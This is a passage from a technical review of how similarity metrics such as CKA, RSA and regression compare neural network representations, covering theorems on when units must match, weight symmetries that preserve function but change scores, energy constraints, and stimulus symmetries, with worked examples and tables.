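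This makes precise the contravariance principle, which Cao and Yamins proposed informally in 2024. They argued that, for an architecture of fixed size, a harder task has fewer solutions, so any two solutions are more likely to resemble each other. They therefore recommended that neuroscientists study animals and models on demanding tasks with natural stimuli, since simplified tasks allow many unrelated solutions. Yamins and Nayebi cite supporting evidence from Huang and colleagues (2025), who found that harder tasks made the dynamics of recurrent networks more similar across training runs, even as their weights became more different. This finding is evidence that the networks share computations, but not specifically that they share axes.

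The number m(ε) is hard to measure. Yamins and Nayebi expect m(ε)/d to be moderate or high in many trained networks, partly because larger language models keep improving, which suggests that their extra capacity is useful. But those improvements come from enlarging whole models along with their data, so we can't infer from them how many units any one layer needs.

Yamins and Nayebi suggest estimating m(ε) by pruning layers or retraining narrower ones. If the network still solves the task with 200 units in a layer, m(ε) is at most 200. But the guarantee needs a lower limit on m(ε), and failing to train a narrower network doesn't prove that no narrower network can solve the task.

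A researcher with a particular network can count its used units directly instead of using m(ε), since the theorem matches all of them. But the definition of a used unit is lenient, and most ReLU units in an untrained network would probably meet it too. The theorem therefore depends mainly on its other premise, that the two networks agree up to affine maps at both layers.

### When the layers agree only approximately

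Real networks never agree exactly, so Yamins and Nayebi also prove a version that allows errors. Let ω₁ and ω₂ be the root-mean-square errors of the best affine maps at the two layers. They score how well a unit b in B matches a unit a in A by

1 − ‖b − αa‖ / (‖b‖ + |α|‖a‖),

using the best scale α for ReLU and α = 1 for softplus. They count a match if the score is at least a chosen threshold θ. For ReLU units centred on zero, two uncorrelated units score 0.29 and a threshold of 0.9 corresponds to a correlation of 0.98.

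The fraction of A's units that match is then at least

m(ε)/d − (‖W‖ω₁ + ω₂)² / (κ²d),

where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which B's next weight matrix can stretch a vector. The constant κ depends on θ and on the set of networks under comparison. Yamins and Nayebi prove that κ is greater than zero, provided that the weights and the maps stay within fixed limits. They do so by contradiction: if κ were zero, some sequence of badly matched networks would converge to a pair that agrees exactly at both layers but has mismatched units, which the exact theorem rules out.

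The guarantee depends heavily on κ, but the proof gives no value for it. Suppose the squared error term (‖W‖ω₁ + ω₂)² is 1 in the layer of 512 units with m(ε) = 384. At least 55% of the units must match if κ = 0.1, but if κ = 0.05, the bound is negative and guarantees nothing. The result is more informative about trends. If two sequences of networks approach exact affine agreement at both layers, every unit that the task requires eventually passes any threshold below 1.

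### Zippering from the last layer to the first

Weak–strong equivalence doesn't explain why two networks would agree at adjacent layers. Yamins and Nayebi's zippering theorem starts from agreement at the last layer alone and derives unit-for-unit matches at earlier layers. The name comes from measurements by Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), who found in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* that separately trained convnets agreed closely up to a linear map before each nonlinearity and less well after it. That drop shows that the units did not match completely, because ReLU units that matched up to positive scales would agree equally well before and after.

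The proof works backwards. Suppose B's layer 5 is an affine function of A's layer 5. Each layer-5 value is a weighted sum of the outputs of layer 4,

b + Σ_j v_j φ(g_j(x)),

where φ is the nonlinearity and g_j(x) is the value of unit j for the network's original input x. Applying the affine map to A's layer 5 changes b and the weights v_j but leaves the functions g_j alone. There are now two expressions for B's layer 5, one built from A's layer-4 units and the other from B's. If only one set of units can produce that function, the two sets must match. The same argument then moves from layer 4 to layer 3, and so on.

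Different units can produce the same function after ReLU. For example, g(x) = x and h(x) = x − ReLU(−x − 1) are equal when x is at least −1. At x = −2 they are −2 and −3, but ReLU turns both into 0. The same happens for every x below −1, so later layers receive the same input from either unit.

Softplus networks have their own coincidences. If κ = softplus(η), with κ now just a number that depends on η, then for every t

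softplus(η − softplus(t)) + softplus(η − softplus(κ − t)) = κ.

With η = 0 and t = 0, for instance, the two terms are 0.405 and 0.288, which sum to κ = 0.693. One network can therefore compute the first term directly while another computes κ minus the second term. Yamins and Nayebi use this to build two networks with the same output but different units in the middle. The construction requires three of each network's 15 parameters to be exactly −1, 0 and 0, so a small random change to those weights would break it.

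The zippering theorem excludes such cases with two kinds of assumption. The first, minimality, is that every unit leaves a nonlinear trace that no other unit in its layer shares. For ReLU, this trace is a bend in a region where the earlier layers act linearly. The second is that these traces are enough to reconstruct the whole unit. For ReLU, all of a unit's bends must also match bends of a single unit in the other network. Yamins and Nayebi consider this last condition blunt and suspect that they don't yet fully understand how best to handle ReLU.

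Under these assumptions, the matched units are equal for softplus and equal up to a positive scale for ReLU. The networks can differ in depth. In a deeper network, the partners of one layer's units may lie in several nearby layers, as long as no unit's role is split among several partners. Yamins and Nayebi also extend the theory to the MLP units and attention heads of transformers, but not to the coordinates of the residual stream. For GELU, a smooth nonlinearity common in transformers, they expect the adjacent-layer theorem to extend easily, but zippering would need a new proof.

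### How quickly the zippering bound weakens

If the last layers agree only approximately, each step backwards can multiply the error by a constant L. This constant is large if some change to a layer's units barely affects the next layer, because a small error there can then hide a large mismatch. For a layer with d units, the fraction that match with a score of at least θ is at least

1 − e² × (product of the L values)² / ((1 − θ)²c²d),

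where e is the root-mean-square error at the last layer. The constant c is 1 for ReLU, with each unit's values scaled to a root-mean-square of 1. For softplus, it is a lower limit on how much each unit varies. The bound also requires e to be small enough at the start for the error to stay within the range where each L is valid.

Suppose a ReLU layer has d = 1,000 units, the threshold θ is 0.9, and every L is 2. Five steps back, the squared product of the L values is 2¹⁰ = 1,024, while (1 − θ)²d is 10. The table gives the guaranteed fraction of matching units if the error is within the valid range.

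| Squared error at the last layer | 1 step back | 5 steps back | 10 steps back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1.000 | 0.990 | None |
| 0.001 | 1.000 | 0.898 | None |
| 0.01 | 0.996 | None | None |

A squared error of 0.001 thus guarantees that about 90% of the units match five layers back, but an error of 0.01 gives no guarantee. Even 0.001 is a very strict requirement, because it is the total over all the units of the last layer. If that layer has 1,000 outputs with a variance of 1 each, an error of 0.001 means an R² of 0.999999.

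Because the bound describes the worst case, networks can match much better than it guarantees. Yamins and Nayebi don't calculate L for any architecture, so their theorem does not yet predict how many units should match in a real pair of networks.

### Testing the assumptions

The zippering theorem assumes that two networks' last layers agree up to an affine map, which is a stronger condition than equal performance. On a task with numerical targets, two networks with low error must have similar outputs. But a classifier only needs to give the correct class the highest score, so two classifiers can be equally accurate while making different mistakes, or choose the same classes with quite different scores. The theorem therefore doesn't establish Yamins and Nayebi's suggestion that good performance on a hard task eventually forces units to match.

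Minimality is doubtful in wide networks, which may contain duplicate or nearly useless units. The proofs can ignore exact duplicates because they count each distinct axis once, though the number of copies still affects RSA scores. Near-duplicates satisfy the exact definition of minimality but worsen the constants in the approximate theorems. Yamins and Nayebi speculate that brains might be close to minimal because redundant activity uses energy, and they leave measurements of minimality to future work.

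They also argue that their conditions are generic, meaning that exceptions have zero probability if the weights are drawn from a continuous distribution. The proofs assume that each relevant region of parameter space contains at least one network that meets the conditions, and then show that exceptions within that region are negligible.

Hidden symmetries limit how far a ReLU network's function determines its weights. They are changes to the weights that preserve the function, other than reordering units or rescaling them by positive factors. Petzka and colleagues proved in 2020 that two-layer ReLU networks have no hidden symmetries unless two units bend in exactly the same place, according to the survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025). In *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023) proved that weights without hidden symmetries exist for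 any architecture in which no layer is narrower than the input. But their experiments on untrained networks indicated that the probability of having no hidden symmetries falls towards 0 as depth increases, and rises towards 1 as width and input dimension increase.

These findings are compatible with Yamins and Nayebi's because networks with hidden symmetries can fill whole regions of parameter space, and no network in those regions meets the assumptions. This happens, for example, if a later ReLU outputs zero at every input where an earlier unit's output bends. The assumptions may therefore hold generically in suitable regions and still fail for most deep, narrow networks.

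*Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) offers some support. It proves that every deep ReLU architecture with a width of at least two has the largest functional dimension one could expect. This means that for some choice of weights, small changes to them can alter the function in as many independent ways as possible, once rescaling is discounted. The result shows that at least one favourable network exists, as Yamins and Nayebi's proofs require, but not that one exists in every region they consider.

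Training adds another uncertainty because it doesn't produce uniformly random weights. Yamins and Nayebi see no immediate reason why it should favour the exceptional cases, but they haven't proved that it avoids them. There is some cause for caution because two of the three special weights in the softplus example are zero, and some common penalties push many weights to exactly zero.

The paper is also a recent preprint, dated August 2026. Its authors had known the exact weak–strong theorem and an outline of its proof for some years, but they report that ChatGPT-5.5-Pro helped with key steps of the zippering proofs. The model identified the right notion of minimality for softplus, suggested the proof of a central lemma, and found the softplus coincidence above after several hours. They say they verified all the final proofs and take full responsibility for them.

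The theorems help explain why two networks' units might not match. They imply that the networks must disagree somewhere at the adjacent layers even after the best affine maps, or that some of the units must be redundant or unused. At least one of these must be true of the convnets that Brown and colleagues compared, whose units matched only partly even in very wide networks.

### Non-negative activity and the cost of energy

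Another explanation for privileged axes comes from biology. Neurons cannot fire at negative rates, and every spike uses energy. In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, Whittington and colleagues (2022) use mathematics and simulations to argue that these two constraints lead individual neurons to respond to single factors of a task.

Suppose a task has two factors, a and b, each equal to −1 or 1, with all four combinations equally common. Two neurons must represent both factors, and each neuron adds the smallest constant that keeps its firing rate from going below zero. Energy here is the mean squared firing rate, summed over the neurons.

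If each neuron represents one factor, the rates are a + 1 and b + 1. Each is 0 half the time and 2 the other half, so the total energy is 4. If the code is rotated by 45 degrees, the first neuron's rate is (a + b)/√2 + √2, which takes the values 0, √2, √2 and 2√2. The second neuron takes the same values for different combinations of a and b, so the total energy is 6. A linear readout can recover a and b equally well from either code. The rotated code uses more energy because its responses fall further below their average, so each neuron needs a larger constant.

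The axes that minimise energy do not always match the factors, though. Suppose the only combinations of a and b are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the factors never reach their extremes together. The rotated code then has an energy of 2, compared with 3 for the code with one factor per neuron. Whether neurons should specialise therefore depends on which combinations of factors occur, as well as on the constraints.

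*How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) places this argument within a broader account of how biology limits neural codes. The energy neurons use fixes the scale of their activity, and the fact that firing rates can't be negative fixes its rotation. Differences between individual neurons can also make their order matter, which favors clustering of neurons with similar tuning.

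The energy account applies less directly to most artificial networks. ReLU outputs are non-negative, but as Whittington and colleagues note, machine-learning researchers usually penalise large weights and, less often, activity. The energy account predicts what a unit should represent, even in a single network, whereas weak–strong equivalence predicts that units will match across networks without implying that they represent anything a person could name. Under the energy account, two networks will share axes if the same factors take the least energy to represent in both. Training ReLU networks on tasks with known factors, with and without a penalty on activity, could separate the two explanations. If energy use explains the axes, the penalty should make units line up more closely with the factors.

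## Weight changes that preserve function but alter similarity scores

CKA, RSA and Procrustes compare all the units in a layer, whether or not they affect the network's output. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore get a low similarity score.

A network with one hidden layer shows why. Its output is

f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ),

where wⱼ and bⱼ are unit j's incoming weights and bias, σ is the activation function, and the readout aⱼ holds the weights from unit j to the outputs. If the column vⱼ lists unit j's activations over the stimuli, the layer's similarity matrix is

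XXᵀ = Σⱼ vⱼvⱼᵀ.

The output depends on each unit's readout, but the similarity matrix does not. A unit with a readout of zero therefore has no effect on the output, yet it adds as much to the similarity matrix as an essential unit with activations of the same size.

### A catalogue of changes

Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, list changes to such a network that preserve its output for every possible input. Four of them are simple:

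- **Reordering.** Both sums run over all the units, so their order affects neither the output nor the similarity matrix.
- **Rescaling.** For any positive α, ReLU(αz) = α ReLU(z), so (a/α) ReLU(αz) = a ReLU(z). The output stays the same, but the unit's term in the similarity matrix grows by a factor of α².
- **Copying.** M units with the same incoming weights and bias can replace one unit if their readouts add up to the original readout. The unit's term becomes M vvᵀ. The split need not be even: readouts of 5 and −4 can replace a readout of 1.
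- **Cancelling.** A group of units with the same incoming weights and bias has no effect if its readouts add up to zero. The simplest such group is a single unit with a readout of zero. Because the incoming weights are arbitrary, this can add any feature that one unit can compute.

Copying and cancelling work with any activation function, but other changes depend on how σ(−z) relates to σ(z). For tanh, σ(−z) = −σ(z), so reversing the signs of a unit's incoming weights, bias and readout doesn't change the output. It doesn't change the similarity matrix either, since (−v)(−v)ᵀ = vvᵀ. But the correlation between the reversed unit and the original is −1, so a matching score that uses signed correlations can fall.

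ReLU units allow a less obvious change. The function max(0, 1 − |x|), whose graph looks like a tent, equals

ReLU(x + 1) − 2 ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1).

Three ReLU units with inputs x + 1, x and x − 1 and readout weights 1, −2 and 1 produce a tent function. Reversing the sign of each unit's input gives three different units, but the same readout weights still produce the same tent. Because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, the outputs of the two versions differ by (x + 1) − 2x + (x − 1) = 0.

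Both versions need all three of their units, because the tent has three bends and each ReLU unit can supply only one. Their activations after the ReLU still have different geometries. For the stimuli −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, the first version gives −2 and −1 identical activations and separates 1 from 2. The second does the reverse. Linear CKA between them is 0.67, and even linear regression reaches an R² of only 0.86. Before the ReLU, each unit in one version is exactly −1 times its partner in the other, which meets Yamins and Nayebi's definition of strong alignment. The measured similarity therefore depends on whether a researcher records activity before or after the nonlinearity.

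Theiss and colleagues classified common activation functions by the changes they allow:

| Activation function | Rescaling by a positive number | Relation between σ(z) and σ(−z) |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, leaky ReLU | Yes | Their difference is linear in z |
| GELU, SiLU, softplus | No | Their difference is z |
| tanh | No | They add up to 0 |
| Sigmoid | No | They add up to 1 |
| ELU, mish | No | Neither a linear difference nor a constant sum |

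### Which linear changes a layer tolerates

Copying and cancelling change the number of units. If the number stays fixed, a natural question is which invertible matrices A can act on a layer's values before the nonlinearity so that a later linear step can still recover the original outputs. This requires a matrix B and a constant vector c such that, for every z,

σ(Az) = Bσ(z) + c.

Each entry on the right side is a sum of functions of single coordinates of z. If a row of A mixes two coordinates, the left side contains a term such as σ(rz₁ + sz₂). When σ is continuous, this term can be written as a function of z₁ plus a function of z₂ only if σ is affine. For any other continuous σ, each new unit must therefore be a multiple of one old unit.

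The activation function also determines which multiples preserve the network's function. ReLU allows any positive number, tanh allows 1 and −1, and GELU allows only 1. Sigmoid allows 1 and −1 because σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), and the next layer's bias can absorb the constant 1. In a linear network, σ(z) = z, so B = A works for every invertible A.

Of the changes to a ReLU layer that preserve the network's function, only reordering the units and rescaling them all by the same factor leave CKA unchanged. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) cites 2022 work by Godfrey and colleagues as one of the efforts to design metrics that are invariant to an architecture's built-in symmetries.

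### Adding, duplicating and scaling features

Theiss and colleagues prove that, apart from reordering, every change in their catalogue adds a column to the activation matrix, duplicates a column, multiplies a column by a nonzero number, or does some combination of these. The reverse operations remove columns or undo the scaling. The tent example amounts to adding three columns and removing three others. This lets them split the similarity matrix into terms for features the function needs and terms for features it doesn't.

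Duplicating features can alone make two equivalent networks look unrelated. Suppose a function needs two features, u and v, which are uncorrelated over the stimuli and have equal variance. Network A has M copies of u and one of v, while network B has one copy of u and M of v. Both compute the same function because each network divides a feature's readout among its copies.

After centring the features and scaling them to length 1, the similarity matrices are

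XXᵀ = M uuᵀ + vvᵀ and YYᵀ = uuᵀ + M vvᵀ.

Their inner product is M + M = 2M, and each has norm √(M² + 1). Linear CKA is therefore 2M/(M² + 1), which is about 0.20 for M = 10. Regression remains perfect in both directions because each network contains both features.

The next table gives the other scores for the same pair. RSA depends on the stimuli, so its column uses layer A's responses u₁ and u₂ from the earlier comparison of metrics, with inner products and Pearson correlation.

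| Copies M | Linear CKA | Procrustes cosine | RSA | Matching correlation | Regression R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.75 | −0.14 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.57 | −0.34 | 0.18 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.20 | −0.48 | 0.02 | 1 |

Matching individual units has the same problem. Each network has M + 1 units, but one-to-one matching can pair only one copy of u and one copy of v with a copy of the same unit in the other network, so the average correlation is 2/(M + 1). Both networks contain the same axes, and the score is low only because they repeat each axis a different number of times.

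Multiplying a unit's activations by √M has the same effect on the similarity matrix as making M copies of the unit. A ReLU network with only two units can therefore produce the same CKA, Procrustes and RSA scores as a network with duplicated units. GELU doesn't allow exact rescaling, but a GELU network can still change a feature's weight in the similarity matrix by copying it.

Copying and scaling units don't affect regression scores, but adding features does. Suppose network A has only the units u and v, while network B also has eight idle units whose activations have the same variance and are uncorrelated with u, v and each other. Regression from B to A is perfect, but regression from A to B explains only two of B's ten units, so its R² is 0.2. The CKA between the two networks is 0.45.

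### Linear networks and the effect of small norms

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied networks with two linear layers, for which they could describe every optimal solution exactly. Applying any invertible linear map to the hidden layer of such a network leaves its output unchanged if the readout undoes the map. The hidden layer can also respond to inputs that are irrelevant to the task, as long as the readout cancels or ignores those responses.

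Braun and colleagues compared four types of solution:

| Type of solution | What it minimises, besides the training error | Similarity matrix |
|---|---|---|
| General | Nothing | Almost unrestricted |
| Least-squares | ‖W₂W₁‖², the size of the overall map | Almost unrestricted |
| Minimum representation norm | ‖hidden activations‖² + ‖W₂‖² | Unique |
| Minimum weight norm | ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² | Unique |

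To show how much freedom the first two types allow, they used a task in which a network learned where items belong in a hierarchy. They found an optimal solution whose hidden representations of the items formed the outline of an elephant. Under both minimum-norm rules, by contrast, the similarity matrices depended only on the training data. These rules fixed the geometry but not the axes, because individual units could still differ by a rotation.

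A small example shows how a norm can determine the representational geometry. Suppose a network receives two uncorrelated inputs with mean zero, x₁ and x₂, and must output 4x₁ and x₂. Its hidden units compute px₁ and qx₂, and its readout weights are 4/p and 1/q, so any nonzero p and q give the correct outputs. Over all the stimuli, the squared values of x₁ sum to 1 and those of x₂ sum to 16.

The minimum weight norm solution minimizes p² + 16/p² and q² + 1/q², which gives p² = 4 and q² = 1. The hidden units then have squared lengths of 4 and 16. The minimum representation norm solution replaces q² with 16q² in the second sum, because x₂ varies more. This gives q² = ¼ and leaves p² at 4, so both hidden units have a squared length of 4. Each rule gives a single answer, but the two answers differ, with a CKA of 0.86 between them. Braun and colleagues show that the two rules agree if the inputs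 are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

They also asked what might lead a network to one of these geometries. Good performance on new data doesn't favour any particular one, since solutions with the lowest error on a second dataset can still have almost any hidden geometry. Resistance to input noise doesn't either, because such noise passes through the whole network. Its effect therefore depends only on W₂W₁, and every least-squares solution resists it equally well.

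With noise in the weights, by contrast, an error in a readout weight matters more when hidden activity is large, and an error in an incoming weight matters more when the readouts are large. If the noise in the two layers is suitably scaled, the expected loss is lowest for exactly the solutions with minimum representation norm. Systems might therefore develop similar geometries because they must tolerate unreliable weights, as well as because they perform the same task.

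These differences affected standard comparisons in simulations where Braun and colleagues let the networks' weights drift among solutions of the same type without changing the networks' function. RSA scores fluctuated unpredictably if either network was a least-squares solution, and stayed constant if both were minimum-norm solutions. Regression scores depended more on the types of solution than on whether the networks computed the same function. They were lowest when a minimum-norm network was used to predict a least-squares one, because the least-squares network also represented irrelevant inputs.

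### Tests on ReLU networks

To see whether similar effects occur in nonlinear networks, Braun and colleagues trained ReLU networks with 1,024 hidden units to recognise MNIST handwritten digits. They started from small random weights, which led to hidden representations organised by digit. In one network, they then altered the activations for 1,024 training images until together they formed a picture of two elephants. The network still assigned the same label to every training image.

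That change preserved the labels but not the exact outputs. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth cite Ding and colleagues (2021) and Davari and colleagues (2023) for related earlier transformations that preserve function but change the similarity matrix.

Braun and colleagues also made exact changes to networks trained from eight random starts. They rescaled units, duplicated them with halved readouts, or added units with readouts of zero. A fourth change altered the incoming weights only along input directions that never varied in the training data, such as pixels that are always blank. Without noise, none of these changes increased the test error.

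Noise in the weights harmed the networks with rescaled, duplicated or added units more than it harmed the originals. Duplication did less damage than the other two changes because independent errors in the copies partly averaged out. The fourth change did not affect sensitivity to weight noise, but it alone made the networks more sensitive to input noise. These results match the linear theory, although they cover only one dataset and one hidden layer.

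Theiss and colleagues used a smaller task, XOR, to compare different solutions. A network receives two inputs, each −1 or 1, and must report whether their signs differ. They trained 1,000 ReLU networks with two hidden units, and 296 reached almost zero loss. These fell into six groups. In three, the output depended only on x₂ − x₁, and in the other three it depended only on x₁ + x₂. Idealised examples from the two families are

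(|x₂ − x₁| − 1)/√2 and (1 − |x₁ + x₂|)/√2.

Both functions give 0.71 when the signs of the two inputs differ and −0.71 when they match, but the functions disagree elsewhere. At (0, 0), for example, the first gives −0.71 and the second gives 0.71. The similarity matrices of the two families were nearly uncorrelated, so two networks can solve the same task with different functions and different geometries.

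They then took a network from one family, added a unit from the other, gave it a readout weight of zero, and duplicated and enlarged it. The network's function stayed the same, but its similarity matrix became highly correlated with that of the opposite family. They used the same method to make networks with identical functions whose similarity matrices were nearly uncorrelated. The experiment shows that a similarity score can mislead in either direction. It does not show how often training produces such cases, because they built these wider networks by hand.

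Theiss and colleagues argue that the contravariance principle can fail for networks with spare units. If networks become wider as tasks become harder, the extra units leave room for more copies and idle features, so the range of geometries need not narrow. This doesn't contradict Yamins and Nayebi's theorems, which exclude redundant units.

A preference for small weights could reduce the redundancy. Theiss and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, all versions of a ReLU network with the smallest sum of squared weights have the same similarity matrix, to which idle features contribute nothing. All six XOR solutions meet those conditions, so each has a single minimum-norm geometry at every width of two or more units.

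## Symmetries in the stimuli

Even a network with no spare units can have many equally good geometries if its stimuli have a symmetry. Suppose a network represents the direction of an arrow, and all directions are equally common. Its units might prefer 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, or 20°, 110°, 200° and 290°. Both sets suit the task equally well. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth show that such sets can still produce different similarity matrices.

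### Four units around a circle

In their simplest model, each stimulus is a point on a circle at angle θ. Four ReLU units have preferred angles φ, φ + 90°, φ + 180° and φ + 270°, where φ is the offset of the whole set. The unit with preferred angle θᵢ responds with

hᵢ(θ) = ReLU(cos(θ − θᵢ)).

Each unit is active over half the circle, so two units respond to almost every stimulus. Three evenly spaced units would not be enough, because some stimuli would then activate only one unit, and its response can't show which side of its preferred angle the stimulus is on.

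A linear readout recovers the stimulus exactly at any offset. Opposite units receive inputs z and −z, so subtracting one response from the other gives z, the stimulus's position along the line they share. The two pairs of units give two perpendicular coordinates that determine the point. If the offset changes, rotating the readout weights by the same angle keeps the output the same.

The hidden responses do change, though, as four test stimuli show.

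| Stimulus | Responses at φ = 0° | Responses at φ = 45° |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.71, 0, 0, 0.71 |
| 90° | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.71, 0.71, 0, 0 |
| 180° | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0.71, 0.71, 0 |
| 270° | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0.71, 0.71 |

At an offset of 0°, each stimulus has its own unit, and the similarity matrix is the identity. At 45°, neighbouring stimuli share a unit and their inner product is ½. For any offset φ between 0° and 90°, the inner product of neighbours is sin φ cos φ, which is largest at 45°.

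None of the standard metrics ignores this change. With stimuli spread evenly over the whole circle, these are the scores between offsets of 0° and 45°:

| Metric | Score |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.94 |
| RSA (inner products, Pearson) | 0.90 |
| Linear regression R², either direction | 0.85 |
| CCA | 0.72 |
| Matching correlation | 0.59 |

Regression falls short because the two sets of units bend at different angles, as in the earlier example of a 45-degree rotation before a ReLU. Before the ReLU, both sets are linear functions of the same two coordinates, so they are weakly aligned there, and the outputs computed from them are identical. This doesn't contradict Yamins and Nayebi's theorem about adjacent layers, because the theorem matches units by the bends they produce in the next layer, and here the bends of opposite units cancel, so there are none to match.

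The scores also depend on the choice of stimuli. On the four test stimuli alone, CKA between the same two offsets drops to 0.82, while RSA is 1 for any two offsets that aren't multiples of 90°, because the entries for neighbouring stimuli all change together. A small set of stimuli can therefore exaggerate the effect or hide it completely.

### Why performance stays the same

The argument extends to any symmetry that meets three conditions. First, the symmetry must leave the distribution of stimuli unchanged. Second, applying it to a stimulus must either change the correct answer in the same way or leave the answer unchanged. For example, if the task is to report an arrow's direction, turning the arrow by 30° turns the correct answer by 30°. Third, the loss must not depend on the direction itself, so a 5° error counts equally for every direction.

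If g is the transformation, such as a rotation by 30°, the shifted code responds to gx exactly as the original code responded to x. If the readout also applies g to its answer, the new network's error on gx equals the original network's error on x. Because gx is as common as x, the average loss is the same. If the transformation doesn't change the correct answer, as when the task is to name a rotated object, the readout can stay the same.

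Unlike weight changes that preserve a network's function, a shift in the code changes the function of an imperfect network. The network makes its errors on different stimuli, and only the average error stays the same. Correcting a metric for weight changes that preserve the function therefore doesn't in general remove the effect of such a shift.

Noise in the units doesn't break the equivalence either, as long as the noise depends on the stimulus only through the units' noiseless responses. Noise of a fixed size meets this condition, and so does the Poisson noise that neuroscientists often use to model spike counts. But a task that treats some directions as special breaks the equivalence. If a network must distinguish upright images from tilted ones, for instance, some offsets may work better than others.

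### The exact condition

Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove that the similarity matrix stays the same for all pairs of stimuli if and only if the shift acts on activation space as an orthogonal transformation. For each g, there must be an orthogonal matrix O(g), the same for every stimulus x, such that

h(g⁻¹x) = O(g)h(x).

One direction of the proof is immediate, because orthogonal matrices preserve inner products. For the other, suppose the inner products stay the same. Choose stimuli whose responses form a basis for all the responses. By a standard theorem, two sets of vectors with the same inner products differ only by an orthogonal transformation, so some O(g) carries the original basis responses to the shifted ones. Every other response is a weighted sum of the basis responses, and its inner products with them haven't changed, so O(g) must carry it to its shifted version too.

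A code with two linear units, cos θ and sin θ, meets this condition because turning the stimulus rotates the responses by the same angle. The four ReLU units meet it for turns of 90°, which only reorder the units, but not for smaller turns. The responses to 0° and 90° are perpendicular when φ = 0° but 60° apart when φ = 45°, and rotating activation space cannot change the angle between them. Some networks, called equivariant networks, meet the condition by design. Transforming their input applies a known linear transformation, often a rotation, to each hidden layer.

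### When wide layers still vary

With more units around the circle, the offset matters less. Let Δ be the range of the cosine similarity between two stimuli as the offset varies, for stimuli half a tuning width apart. If n is a multiple of four and each unit still responds to half the circle, then

Δ = (2/n) tan(π/n).

| Units n | Δ |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.500 |
| 8 | 0.104 |
| 16 | 0.025 |
| 32 | 0.006 |

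For large n this is about 2π/n², so doubling the number of units cuts the variation to roughly a quarter. Turning the set by one spacing only relabels the units, and when many units overlap, a smaller turn changes little.

This formula assumes that the units stay broadly tuned as their number grows. If their tuning narrows instead, the overlap stays the same and so does most of the variation. Forty units that each respond to 18° of the circle overlap as much as four that each respond to 180°. Their similarities for stimuli 9° apart vary about as much as those of the four units for stimuli 90° apart. The number of units in a layer is therefore a poor guide to the variation unless we also know how many respond to each stimulus.

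Training can also leave a wide layer with only a few distinct units. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their inputs, on random points in a plane. The networks had 15 hidden ReLU units and learned by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights after each small random batch of data. With one data point per batch, the updates were noisy and the 15 units gathered into four perpendicular directions. As training continued, these four directions kept rotating together, and the similarity matrix changed with them. With 100 points per batch, the units stayed spread out.

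Adding an L1 penalty on the total activity of the hidden units had a similar effect even with large batches. All but four units became inactive, and different runs ended at different offsets. The penalty doesn't favor any offset if the stimuli cover the circle evenly. In the four-unit model, the total activity for a single stimulus varies between 1 and 1.41, but its average over the circle is 1.27 at every offset. A penalty on large weights, which Theiss and colleagues found could fix the geometry of their XOR networks, doesn't favor any offset either, because the weight vectors are equally long at every offset.

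These results bear on a puzzle in neuroscience called representational drift, in which neurons' responses slowly change while an animal's performance stays stable. Earlier models attributed drift to symmetries inside the network and predicted that the similarity matrix would stay the same. But experiments have found that similarity matrices in the cortex change over time. A drifting offset could produce such changes without affecting performance, although that doesn't establish that it did so in those experiments.

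More complex symmetries allow more variation. When the stimuli are directions in d-dimensional space and the units come in opposite pairs, the similarity matrix of the coordinate directions and their opposites has d(d − 1)/2 entries that can vary separately. That is 1 entry for a circle (d = 2), 3 in three dimensions and 45 in ten. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth also expect the number of units needed to suppress the variation to grow exponentially with the dimension of the symmetric set of stimuli.

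### Rotated characters

To test the effect on images, they took one handwritten character from Kuzushiji-MNIST, a collection of cursive Japanese characters, and made 180 rotated copies covering the full circle. The angle isn't an explicit input, so the network has to learn the symmetry from the images. They trained 1,000 autoencoders on these copies from different random starting weights. Each autoencoder had 32 hidden ReLU units. Only some stayed active, and these learned to respond to limited ranges of angles that together covered the circle.

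They estimated each network's offset from the positions of these ranges. In networks with 15 active units, the similarity between two images 25° apart depended on the size of the offset (r = 0.76), but the reconstruction loss did not (r = 0.03). Across pairs of networks, CKA fell as the difference between their offsets grew, with a correlation of −0.91.

This last figure comes from similarity matrices in which every image's response had been scaled to length 1. Without the scaling, as in the usual form of CKA, the correlation was −0.56. Squaring the two figures suggests that the offset accounts for about 83% of the variation in CKA with the scaling and 31% without it, so other differences between the networks matter more in the usual form. The networks also had an activity penalty and a little weight noise, which helped to produce localised units. The experiment shows that the effect can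 survive in learned, irregular codes for images, but it covered only one character and one kind of training.

Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth then showed 360 rotations of the same character to three pretrained vision models, the convnets ResNet-18 and ConvNeXt-Tiny and a small DINOv2 transformer. They shifted the rows and columns of each model's similarity matrix to start from a different angle and compared the result with the original matrix, rather than comparing separately trained copies of the model. CKA changed systematically with the size of the shift, so these models don't meet the orthogonality condition for rotations.

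The test does not show that the shifted codes would work equally well. Objects in photographs are usually upright, so training a model to recognise them could lead it to treat some angles differently. The paper presents the result only as proof that such models can have similarity matrices that depend on the offset. It makes no claim about how common or large the effect is, or whether it matters for what the models do.

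### No axis to prefer

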